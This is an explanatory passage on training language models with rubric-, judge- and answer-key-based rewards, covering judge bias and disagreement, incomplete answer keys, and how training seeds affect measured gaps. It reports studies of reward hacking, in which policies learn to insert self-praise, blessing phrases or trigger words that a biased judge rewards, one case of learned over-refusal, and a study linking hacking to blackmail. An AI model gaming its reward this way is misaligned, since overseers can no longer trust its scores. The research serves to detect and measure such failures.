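The preference for the base model was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Judges without the rubric favoured it 57% of the time and rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics can't explain the milder ratings from these judges, who never saw them, because the model had been trained on the original rubrics. A more likely reason is that the model's answers lengthened less on HealthBench prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400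 characters.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one also reduced this kind of damage. The overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

Another remedy is to change the rubric during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for sources and write research reports, while another language model kept adding criteria based on the first model's latest answers. Some of the new criteria penalised tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. Without these evolving rubrics, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower.

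Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better results on later evaluations. During their main run, the team accidentally ran out of credits for the search service, so searches failed and the reward dropped. Yet the model was significantly better at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before the problem began. The reward also jumped at about step 2,000, after a restart. Evolving rubrics make it even harder to compare rewards with evaluation results, because the same answer can earn different rewards at different times.

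### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking then means that the average bias rises while the average quality stalls or falls. Any score can be written this way, so the equation predicts nothing by itself, and in an ordinary run nobody can observe the parts separately. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bias of their own:

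training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct, using one feature per run.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the feature, and the reward diverged from the clean score, which stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the policy did not learn the feature, which was blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. For the first six, the performance gap compares the model with one trained on the clean score alone. The criterion is IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the rest.

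| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps and is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Features that appeared in successful answers generally spread sooner, probably for the same reason that some rare phrases spread in the arithmetic experiment. Self-praise, which appeared mostly in unsuccessful answers, spread last and did the most damage. A developer who checked for hacking at step 400 would have missed it on both datasets.

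The clean score comes from a language-model judge, Qwen3.5-27B, which has biases, so it is not the same as true quality. Training on the clean score raised the IFBench score by only 1.6 points and lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, from 10.3 to 8.5. The IFBench results are the stronger evidence of harm, because programs can check whether an answer follows that benchmark's instructions.

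### Changing only the judge

If judges have different biases, policies trained on the same rubric with different judges should differ. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* by training Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a judge, accuracy averaged over five training seeds ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

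The HealthBench ranking depends partly on which model grades the answers. GPT-4o-mini was both the evaluator and one of the training judges, and the policy trained with it scored 33.9%, about the same as the 33.8% for the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. When Liu and colleagues regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8% and the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.2%.

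Length limits also affect the measured scores. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached a limit of about 1,000 tokens on 97% of its answers, compared with 4% for the untrained model. It scored 20.8% under that limit, below the untrained model's 26.6%, and 32.2% under a much higher limit on the full set of English prompts. A policy can therefore learn to write far too much even when its judge agrees closely with a panel on individual criteria.

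DR Tulu was less sensitive. Shao and colleagues replaced both the judge and the rubric writer, two GPT-4.1 models, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with the GPT-4.1 models, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Because both roles changed at once, the effect of the judge alone is unknown.

### Agreement among judges

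Averaging the scores of several judges reduces noise and may partly cancel biases that differ between judges, but it does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Liu and colleagues gained little from using a plain average of two judges as the training reward. The resulting model scored 30.7% on HealthBench, between the 29.6% and 33.8% obtained by training with each judge alone.

The score rose to 34.7% when they also ignored the roughly 5% of outputs on which the two judges disagreed most. A version that used another pair of judges and gave more weight to confident ratings reached 36.4%. These gains look fragile. In tests on 1,000 prompts with the first pair, the score was 31.4% without filtering, 27.3% when filtering removed 2% of outputs, 33.0% at 5% and 30.1% at 9%. These erratic changes suggest that chance differences between runs may be as large as the gain. On GPQA Diamond, the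 best ensemble's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

The disagreement was also largely systematic. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of the outputs that the filter removed. It gave 4.99 out of 5 to one answer that contradicted an explicit criterion, while the DeepSeek model gave the same answer 1.96.

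Agreement is also weak evidence that judges are right. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, exactly one of them is wrong. So

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + share of criteria on which both are wrong

Comparing judges with each other measures only the first term. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so that term is about 2 points. The second term could still be large, because if all three judges took "other painkillers" to include paracetamol, they would agree and all be wrong.

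Estimating the second term requires an outside standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions per domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's score for identifying passes and its score for identifying fails. A perfect match scores 100.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
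| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Two judges who were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 68% of criteria. The panel's much higher agreement suggests that its members mostly disagree with the experts on the same criteria. This inference is rough because macro-F1 differs from accuracy, and the experts graded different answers under different rubrics. The experts may also be wrong on some of those criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the panel members' scores are within the range other studies report for agreement between human graders.

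GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the expert comparison gives little reason to side with the panel when it rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited. Some of the 15–28% of new credits counted as wrong under this stronger judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their shares of wrong credits as lower bounds because all three panel judges must reject a criterion, but that holds only if the panel is seldom unanimously wrong. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it matched the experts less well in both domains, and the medical policy trained with it also declined on HealthBench.

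The experts only checked whether answers met the criteria in a rubric, so their decisions don't cover anything the rubric leaves out. The finding that the trained model was better with the rubric and worse without it comes from the same three judges in both cases, and no humans compared the two models' answers.

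## An experiment that changes only the answer key

An answer key, like a rubric, can reward only what its writer thought to include. Chen and colleagues measure the harm from a faulty key in a vocabulary experiment that trains otherwise identical models, some on a model-written key and others on WordNet's own word sets.

### Why a model leaves out answers it would accept

Chen and colleagues first tested answer-key writing on a task where a program can compute the right answer. They showed a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it to list every word that fits. They also had the same model judge each word separately, yes or no, and write the rule as a short program. The scores are F1, which is 1 for a perfect set and falls when the set omits right words or includes wrong ones.

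| Qwen2.5 model | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | not tested |

The models understood the rule and could see every candidate, but they were much worse at listing than at judging. A yes-or-no question requires only one decision, while a model writing a list produces one word at a time and has to decide when to stop, without going back over the words it hasn't mentioned.

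Part of the failure comes from mistakes in writing out the list. In one test, 42% of the words that the smallest model listed were not among the 15 it had seen. Requiring a true-or-false entry for every word, which prevents stopping early, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its judging score. Reasoning before answering helped much more, raising GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, so the weakness mainly affects lists that a model writes without reasoning first.

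Vocabulary questions are harder because there is no rule to apply and no list of candidates to choose from. On 240 of them, the 14-billion-parameter model listed 45% of WordNet's words on average, and only 15% of the words it listed were in WordNet's set. Some of the rest are synonyms that WordNet lacks. Even so, these answer keys both omit correct words and include wrong ones, although the paper's title mentions only omissions.

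Omissions are harder to find afterwards than wrong entries, because a reviewer has to think of the missing entry rather than check one on the list. Chen and colleagues planted errors in correct keys and asked models to review them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. These rates overstate how well the models did, because they also proposed changes to keys without errors. With GPT-5.1 as the reviewer and all 15 candidate words in view, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong entries and by 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

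*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same group met this problem in a system that writes school exercises. As they expanded the rules for writing fill-in-the-blank keys from about 15 to about 42, errors shifted between wrong entries and missing ones. The review prompt even told the model to propose three to five missing answers. An automated grader attributed 316 failures to omissions and 33 to wrong entries, but when it regraded fill-in items it had failed, only 25% failed again, so the ratio shows at most which kind of error was more common.

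Test suites for programs can also be too narrow. Those written by the four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mostly because the models had worked out the wrong expected outputs. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program cut the share of correct programs rejected to at most 5%, but left only 20% to 39% of the suites. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing wrong expected outputs with those of a correct program raised the usable share of suites from 21% to 69%. Neither remedy can be applied to a list of synonyms, because there is no program to run.

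### What an incomplete key does to the reward

Under GRPO, a correct answer that is missing from the answer key can receive a negative advantage. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a model to operate phone apps. The task was to delete an alarm. Six of eight attempts deleted it through the editing screen, one used a long press, and one failed. The table compares a verifier that accepts any deletion with one that accepts only the long press.

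| Attempt | Advantage, any deletion accepted | Advantage, only long press accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Long press (1) | +0.35 | +2.47 |
| Editing screen (6) | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Failure (1) | −2.47 | −0.35 |

Under the narrow verifier, training discourages six correct solutions as strongly as it discourages the failure. This doesn't lower the model's score on the evaluation criterion if the model switches to the listed solution, the long press, which is also correct, but it does if the model never finds that solution, as in the earlier example of the key with holes.

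Chen and colleagues use "starvation" for the loss of reward when a correct answer is missing from the key, and "pollution" for the reward given when an answer matches a wrong entry. How often each occurs in training depends on the model's answers as well as the key. The key for the training experiment omitted 49% of WordNet's words but only about 11% of the untrained model's correct answers, because the model mostly gave common words that were also in the key.

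### The two arms

The researchers built 2,400 questions from WordNet synsets that contain three to eight single words and come with an example sentence. They used 2,040 questions for training and held back 360 for evaluation. The reference key for each question was the synset itself. Qwen2.5-14B also wrote a key for each question in one attempt, without reasoning first. Of its 2,400 keys, 2,157 lacked at least one of the synset's words.

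Both arms of the main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with one word. They used GRPO with eight sampled answers per question, a KL penalty of weight 0.04, and 510 steps, or one pass through the training questions. Each arm had six runs, and each run on the model-written key had a counterpart on the reference key with the same training seed.

Every trained model then answered each held-out question 32 times. The researchers repeated this three times, for a total of 34,560 answers per model. An answer counted as correct if it was in WordNet's synset.

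### The gap in each seed

| Training seed | Model-written key | Reference key | Performance gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 91.2% | 21.8 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 91.1% | 14.7 |
| 3 | 71.1% | 91.4% | 20.3 |
| 4 | 75.4% | 91.1% | 15.7 |
| 5 | 70.0% | 90.4% | 20.4 |
| 6 | 73.3% | 91.4% | 18.1 |
| Mean | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |

The reference key gave higher scores than the model-written key in all six seeds. Its worst run scored 90.4%, 14 points above the best run on the model-written key.

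The paper's text also gives means of 91.3% and 72.2%, a gap of 19.1 points. Those figures come from only the first three seeds, scored on eight answers per question instead of 32. With the more precise 32-answer scoring, the same seeds have a mean gap of 18.9 points. The three seeds the researchers added later average 18.1, so the overall mean is 18.5. The 18.5-point figure is better supported, though the difference hardly matters for the conclusion.

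### Where the lost points went

Chen and colleagues also report "reward pollution", the share of answers accepted by the model-written key that are outside WordNet's set. They did not run a separate arm with a deliberately polluted reward. They measured this share for every model, and it was 26.4% before training, 17.9% after training on the model-written key and 4.1% after training on the reference key. Together with the other published averages, these figures give a rough breakdown of each model's answers, per 100:

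| Answer | Untrained | Trained on model-written key | Trained on reference key |
|---|---|---|---|
| In WordNet's set and on the model-written key | 50 | 64 | 77 |
| In WordNet's set only | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| On the model-written key only | 18 | 14 | 3 |
| On neither | 25 | 13 | 6 |

About 11 of the 18.5 points come from extra answers that only the model-written key accepts. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to pollution, and write that the faulty reward teaches the model to give such answers. But these answers became less common during training with the model-written key, falling from 18 to 14 per 100. That training left most of them in place, whereas training with the reference key removed almost all of them.

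The other 8 points or so are answers that neither key accepts. The model trained on the model-written key got no reward for these answers, yet it kept producing them more than twice as often as the other model did. It also seems to have done slightly worse on its own key, with a mean reward of about 0.78, compared with the 0.80 that the other model would have received. So it had not found the answers that score best on that key, probably because the key's errors weakened the training signal. On the untrained model's answers, the key's Youden index is about 0.47, so random errors of this size would roughly halve the signal in each update. Longer training might therefore have widened or narrowed the gap.

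A developer would have seen no warning in the mean reward, which rose from about 0.68 to 0.78. The score gap even narrowed, from about 12 points to 5.

The researchers had predicted that training on the model-written key would suppress correct answers missing from it and leave the model with a smaller range of correct answers than training on the reference key would. Neither happened. The missing answers made up 11.2% of the model's correct answers before training and 12.1% afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that one pass through the data may be too short for such effects to appear.

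### The same key with other models

The researchers repeated the comparison with four other models, using three seeds each and the earlier, less precise scoring. The answer keys stayed the same, so any change in the gap comes from the model being trained.

| Model | Untrained | Model-written key | Reference key | Performance gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 69.5% | 92.9% | 23.3 |
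| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% | 61.2% | 93.2% | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.0% | 70.1% | 96.6% | 26.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.1% | 63.7% | 91.9% | 28.2 |

The gap was larger for all four than for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the smallest difference in any seed was 20.8 points. A more capable model didn't compensate for the faulty key. Chen and colleagues suggest that, up to a point, more capable models get better at whatever the key rewards, including its errors. The peak at 14 billion parameters may have another cause, since Qwen2.5-14B also wrote the key. The words on its own lists, right or wrong, may be especially easy for it to produce.

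The 72-billion-parameter model scored 3.9 points lower after training on the model-written key than before training. A key that only slowed learning would not lower the score, so training led the model towards either wrong words or good synonyms that are missing from WordNet.

### When the criterion is an incomplete list

The second possibility applies to the whole vocabulary experiment. WordNet is incomplete, so reward pollution is only an upper bound on the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, and the gap in semantic correctness could be smaller than 18.5 points.

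The reference arm also had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of list that the researchers used for evaluation. A model can learn both what words mean and which answers WordNet tends to include. If it learns to prefer answers like "pilot" to answers like "prototype" in the earlier example, it scores higher on the evaluation without necessarily choosing better words.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their vocabulary result shows that training on a key that disagrees with the criterion lowers the score on that criterion, but not that semantic correctness falls by as much. Nobody has checked the answers outside WordNet by hand.

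### A task with an exact answer

To remove this doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on their number task, where a program can check every answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100 descriptions of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and tested it on 60 others, averaging about ten right answers each. The reference arm again trained on the evaluation rule, but its advantage is legitimate here because that rule defines a right answer.

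The model scored 88.8% before training, 95.3% after training on the model-written key and 97.2% after training on the exact key. The gap between the two keys averaged 1.9 points across six seeds (3.0, 1.6, 0.5, 3.2, 0.1 and 3.1). In places the paper still gives an older figure of 2.3 points, which came from the first three seeds and the less precise scoring. Under that scoring, the model-written key came out 0.8 points ahead in one of the six seeds, but the rescoring showed this to be measurement noise. The score ranges for the two keys overlap, unlike in the vocabulary task, with the best run on the model-written key at 97.3% and the worst on the exact key at 96.0%.

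The number task therefore shows that a faulty key can reduce real accuracy somewhat, but not how much of the 18.5-point loss in the vocabulary task is real. Its model-written key was far better, containing 93% of the acceptable numbers and hardly any wrong ones, while the vocabulary keys contained 51% of WordNet's words. The untrained model also had only 11 points left to gain. As a share of the gain available from the exact key, the loss was about 23%, compared with 54% for vocabulary, so the two results look closer by this measure than they do in points (1.9 and 18.5).

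Chen and colleagues take the results on the two tasks as a sign that the harm is greatest where answer keys are hardest to write. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, wording and starting accuracy, so comparing them can't establish how the gap depends on the quality of the key.

### Which answers the key leaves out

Since the vocabulary keys contained both kinds of error, that experiment can't isolate the effect of omissions. The phone app experiment comes closer. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two arms, with a broad verifier that rewarded any successful route and a narrow one that rewarded success only by a single reference route. Both required the model to complete the task, so the narrow verifier made no false positive errors by the criterion. Over three seeds and 465 test episodes, the model scored 51.6% with the broad verifier and 41.1%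 with the narrow one, up from 38.7% before training. Omissions alone thus lowered the score by 10.5 points, out of the 12.9 gained with the broad verifier. But a single accepted route is an extreme case, and the vocabulary keys usually contained the word that the model would have given anyway.

Replacing the reference key does not always measurably lower scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards from a language-model judge that had no reference answers with rewards from an ordinary answer key on mathematics problems. After 100 GRPO steps, the model trained with the judge scored 76.8% on MATH-500 and the one trained with the key scored 76.9%, up from 72.2% before training. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points in the key's favour to 1.50 in the judge's, so using the judge could still lose about a third of the gain.

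An average score can also hide a severe loss in one category. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and A., 2026) reports 814 training runs that taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, and neither its overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate on such questions from 5% to 90%. The model could still name 94% of the capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the answer "I don't know".

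## How much the gap varies across training seeds

Two runs with the same starting model, reward and settings usually produce models with different scores. Chance therefore contributes to every measured performance gap, and a single pair of runs can't show how much.

### What a seed changes

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. For a language model, these are mainly the order of the training questions and the outputs that the policy samples. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents from scratch in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated grid world, so the seed also set their initial weights. Rerunning three of the seeds reproduced the final weights exactly.

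Small differences between runs can grow because the policy learns from its own outputs. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs on average, and training samples 256 outputs per step. Training can't reinforce the exploit until the model has produced it. If its probability stays the same until then, about a quarter of runs will have sampled it by step 12, and about a quarter still won't have by step 54. Runs that have sampled the exploit are then learning from different experience than runs that haven't.

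Studies also differ in what the seed changes. *SimHack* treats two random orders of the same questions as separate training recipes and keeps the order fixed across repeated runs of each recipe. The variation between those runs therefore excludes any effect of question order, which in that study strongly influenced when models began to hack.

### The run as the unit of evidence

Collecting more answers from one trained model gives a more precise estimate of that model's score, but no information about the model that another seed would have produced. In a test of whether one reward produces worse models than another, each training run therefore counts as one observation, even if the evaluation collects tens of thousands of answers from the resulting model.

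In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) show what can happen when researchers count test items instead of training seeds. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward function rewarded correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the model decided correctly but would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

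The researchers then measured how much the decisions relied on the content of the reasoning. They took the share of decisions that changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, and subtracted the share that changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway. For the untrained model, this was 40.3% − 27.7%, or 12.6 percentage points. They did three training runs with each reward.

| Reward | Run | Reliance on reasoning, points | p-value over test items |
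|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | +4.6 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy only | 2 | −7.0 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy only | 3 | +11.0 | 0.0000003 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | 1 | +8.0 | 0.0001 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | 2 | +11.0 | 0.000009 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | 3 | +6.3 | 0.0013 |

Every run's result is statistically significant when test items are the unit of analysis, including those of two accuracy-only runs with opposite signs. Each p-value is valid for its own model, but none supports a conclusion about the reward. If Mendi and Bent had trained only one run per reward, the bonus would have come out ahead in six of the nine possible pairings, behind in two, and tied in one.

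Mendi and Bent conclude that reliance on reasoning varied more between runs than between rewards. Most of the variation between runs came from the accuracy-only runs, which ranged over 18 points, while the runs with the bonus ranged over 5. Because reliance on reasoning isn't a task score, these figures don't show how much a performance gap would vary.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

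The three accuracy-only runs have a mean gap of 2.9 points and a standard deviation of 9.1. The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ, so training more runs would give a better estimate of it but wouldn't make it smaller.

The standard error describes how far the mean of these runs is likely to be from the mean over all possible seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it. Here it is 9.1/√3, or 5.3 points.

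A 95% confidence interval extends from the mean by a multiple of the standard error in each direction. The multiplier is 1.96 with many runs but 4.30 with three, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval for the accuracy-only reward therefore runs from about −20 to +26 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds, intervals computed this way contain the true mean in 95% of experiments.

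An error bar in a chart can show any of these quantities, and for three runs the confidence interval is more than four times as wide as a bar showing one standard error on each side. The bar's width also depends on whether it was calculated over evaluation samples or over training runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with exploitable tests to find out whether a model that learns to hack also misbehaves elsewhere, for example by blackmailing people. They calculated the error bars in their main chart over evaluation samples pooled across runs. They warn that such bars can underestimate the variation between runs, and they also publish a version that calculates the bars over runs and plots each run separately.

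### Splitting the variance

A run's measured score differs from the average over seeds for two reasons. The seed produced a better or worse model than usual, and the evaluation happened to sample better or worse answers from it. For n runs with m evaluation answers each,

variance of the mean score = (between-run variance)/n + (evaluation variance)/(n·m)

The between-run variance is how much the models' true scores vary, and the evaluation variance is how much a single answer's score varies around its model's true score. The standard error is the square root of the total.

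Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right. The score on a single answer then has a standard deviation of about 46 points.

| Runs | Answers per run | Between-run part | Evaluation part | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 360 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

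Doubling the number of runs helps more than collecting a hundred times as many answers, because extra answers reduce only the uncertainty from evaluation. But training a run takes far more compute than evaluating one, so it makes sense to collect enough answers to keep that uncertainty small and use the remaining compute for more runs.

Reveron-Fonseca compared two agents that had to pick up a red ball on a small map, one with a memory and one without. The study trained each with the same 30 seeds, tested them on 64 new maps, and then evaluated every finished agent three more times to separate evaluation noise from real differences between trained agents. The agent with memory succeeded on 84.0% of maps and the other on 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points. Evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance of this gap across seeds, and real differences accounted for the rest.

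The number of seeds needed to detect a gap follows from that variance. For a paired comparison with an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

number of seeds = 7.85 × (variance of the gap across seeds) / (true gap)²

In this task, detecting a true gap of 20 points takes 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 5 points takes 43, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. For the 5-point gap, evaluating each run three times instead of once lowers the number of seeds only from 43 to 36, and by the same formula, even unlimited evaluation would still require about 32.

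The estimate of 3 seeds is too low because the formula treats the variance as known, when it has to be estimated from only three results. The published seed counts imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 11.6 points. With that spread, a t-test on three seeds would detect a 20-point gap only about 38% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about five. The correction matters less for larger numbers of seeds. All of these figures come from one small task, so another experiment would need its own estimate of the variance.

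Yes-or-no summaries can be much noisier than scores. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no result, and repeating the evaluations changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Each check used only 32 maps, so success rates near the threshold had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would require 93 seeds.

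The choice of test questions adds another source of error if the claim extends beyond them. Both arms usually answer the same questions, so questions that are equally hard for both don't affect the gap. But one arm might do relatively better on a different set. For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 seeds for a claim about the fixed maps and 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding test maps would reach that precision with far fewer resources.

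### Paired and unpaired seeds

Researchers can train both arms with the same seeds and subtract the scores pair by pair. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two arms, the variance of the mean gap over n pairs is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × covariance)/n

The covariance is positive if seeds that do well in one arm also tend to do well in the other. If the covariance is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the variance, and the formula reduces to the one for unpaired runs.

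Pairing seems to help little in practice. The two grid-world agents' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the scores were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 12.0, only slightly more than the 11.6 implied for the paired gap. In the vocabulary experiment with six seeds per answer key, the standard deviation would be 2.9 points if the scores were unrelated, compared with 2.8 for the paired gap. This is unsurprising when the arms have different rewards. Both runs may begin with the same questions and even the same sampled outputs, but different rewards produce different updates, and the two models then write different outputs.

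In the 16-run experiment with random rewards described earlier, Mao and colleagues kept the pairing intact by training two versions of OLMo-2 on exactly the same saved outputs and rewards for 500 updates. Any difference between the two versions then had to come from the models themselves. However, neither model learns from its own current outputs, so this design leaves out the feedback that makes reward hacking spread.

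### The smallest possible p-value

With few runs, it is hard to check whether scores are normally distributed. An exact permutation test does not assume that they are. If the reward made no difference, every way of assigning the labels "proxy" and "criterion" to the runs would be equally likely. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of all possible assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

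Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. The result is strongest when every run in one group beats every run in the other. Only that split and its mirror image give such a large difference, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

When seeds are paired, the test swaps labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's gap. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. If all the gaps have the same sign, the p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

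| Runs per arm | Ways to split the runs | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

With three runs per arm, neither test can reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gap, so a non-significant result is no evidence that two rewards are equally good. The paired test needs at least six seeds to reach it, and with six, all the differences must have the same sign, as they did in the vocabulary experiment. The paired test has higher minimum p-values because it allows fewer rearrangements, which is a disadvantage if pairing hardly reduces the variance.

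The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.50 for the six runs in the *Why2Speak* table, because 10 of the 20 ways to split the runs into two groups produce a difference at least as large as the observed 5.6 points. The same data gave p-values below 0.03 for every run with test items rather than runs as the unit of analysis.

In one condition, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping this would stop hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, but it had the opposite effect. The four hacking runs in this condition had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five hacking runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, and the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with this design. The numerator is 1 rather than 2 because, when the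 groups differ in size, the mirror-image split need not give an equally large difference.

Once the two arms' scores no longer overlap, the p-value is the same whether the arms are a tenth of a point or 20 points apart, so a low p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap. In a later part of the grid-world study, the agent with memory scored 3.3 points higher over 20 seeds than a larger agent that had no memory but was told the time step, with a corrected p-value of 0.041. Reveron-Fonseca had decided beforehand that the result would support the hypothesis only if the gap reached 15 points, so it did not count in the hypothesis's favour.

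That comparison also changed the interpretation of the original 25-point gap. The agent with memory had won on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the gap was clearly real. But most of it disappeared when the agent without memory was given the elapsed time in the episode. When two arms differ in more than one way, running more seeds can confirm that there is a gap but can't show which difference caused it.

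### How quickly intervals narrow

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals shrink with more seeds. They trained simulated robots to complete tasks while avoiding hazards, using eight training algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. To compare tasks, they expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean. On average, this half-width was about 90% with 2 seeds, 40% with 3 and 22% with 5.

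Between 2 and 5 seeds, dividing by the square root of the number of runs would narrow the confidence interval by only about a third. Most of the rest of the narrowing presumably comes from the t multiplier, which drops from 12.7 to 2.8 because more runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation. Beyond five seeds, the multiplier falls much less, and Tomilin and colleagues found that the intervals narrowed slowly.

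The half-width varied widely between tasks. With 10 seeds, it was about 5% of the mean on two tasks and about 30% on three others. These are relative errors of single scores for simulated robots, so they can't be applied to language models or to gaps. A gap is smaller than the scores it compares, so the same absolute error would be a larger percentage of it.

On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores and the next 17 did not. A narrow interval from three runs can therefore be due to luck, and there is no way to tell from those three scores alone.

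### When some runs hack and others do not

Agreement among a few runs is especially misleading when training has two typical outcomes. Suppose runs that find an exploit end with a criterion score of about 10, and the rest end with about 80. If 30% of seeds lead to an exploit, the mean is about 59, which is far from any run's score. The standard deviation is about 32 points, almost all of it due to the difference between the two kinds of run.

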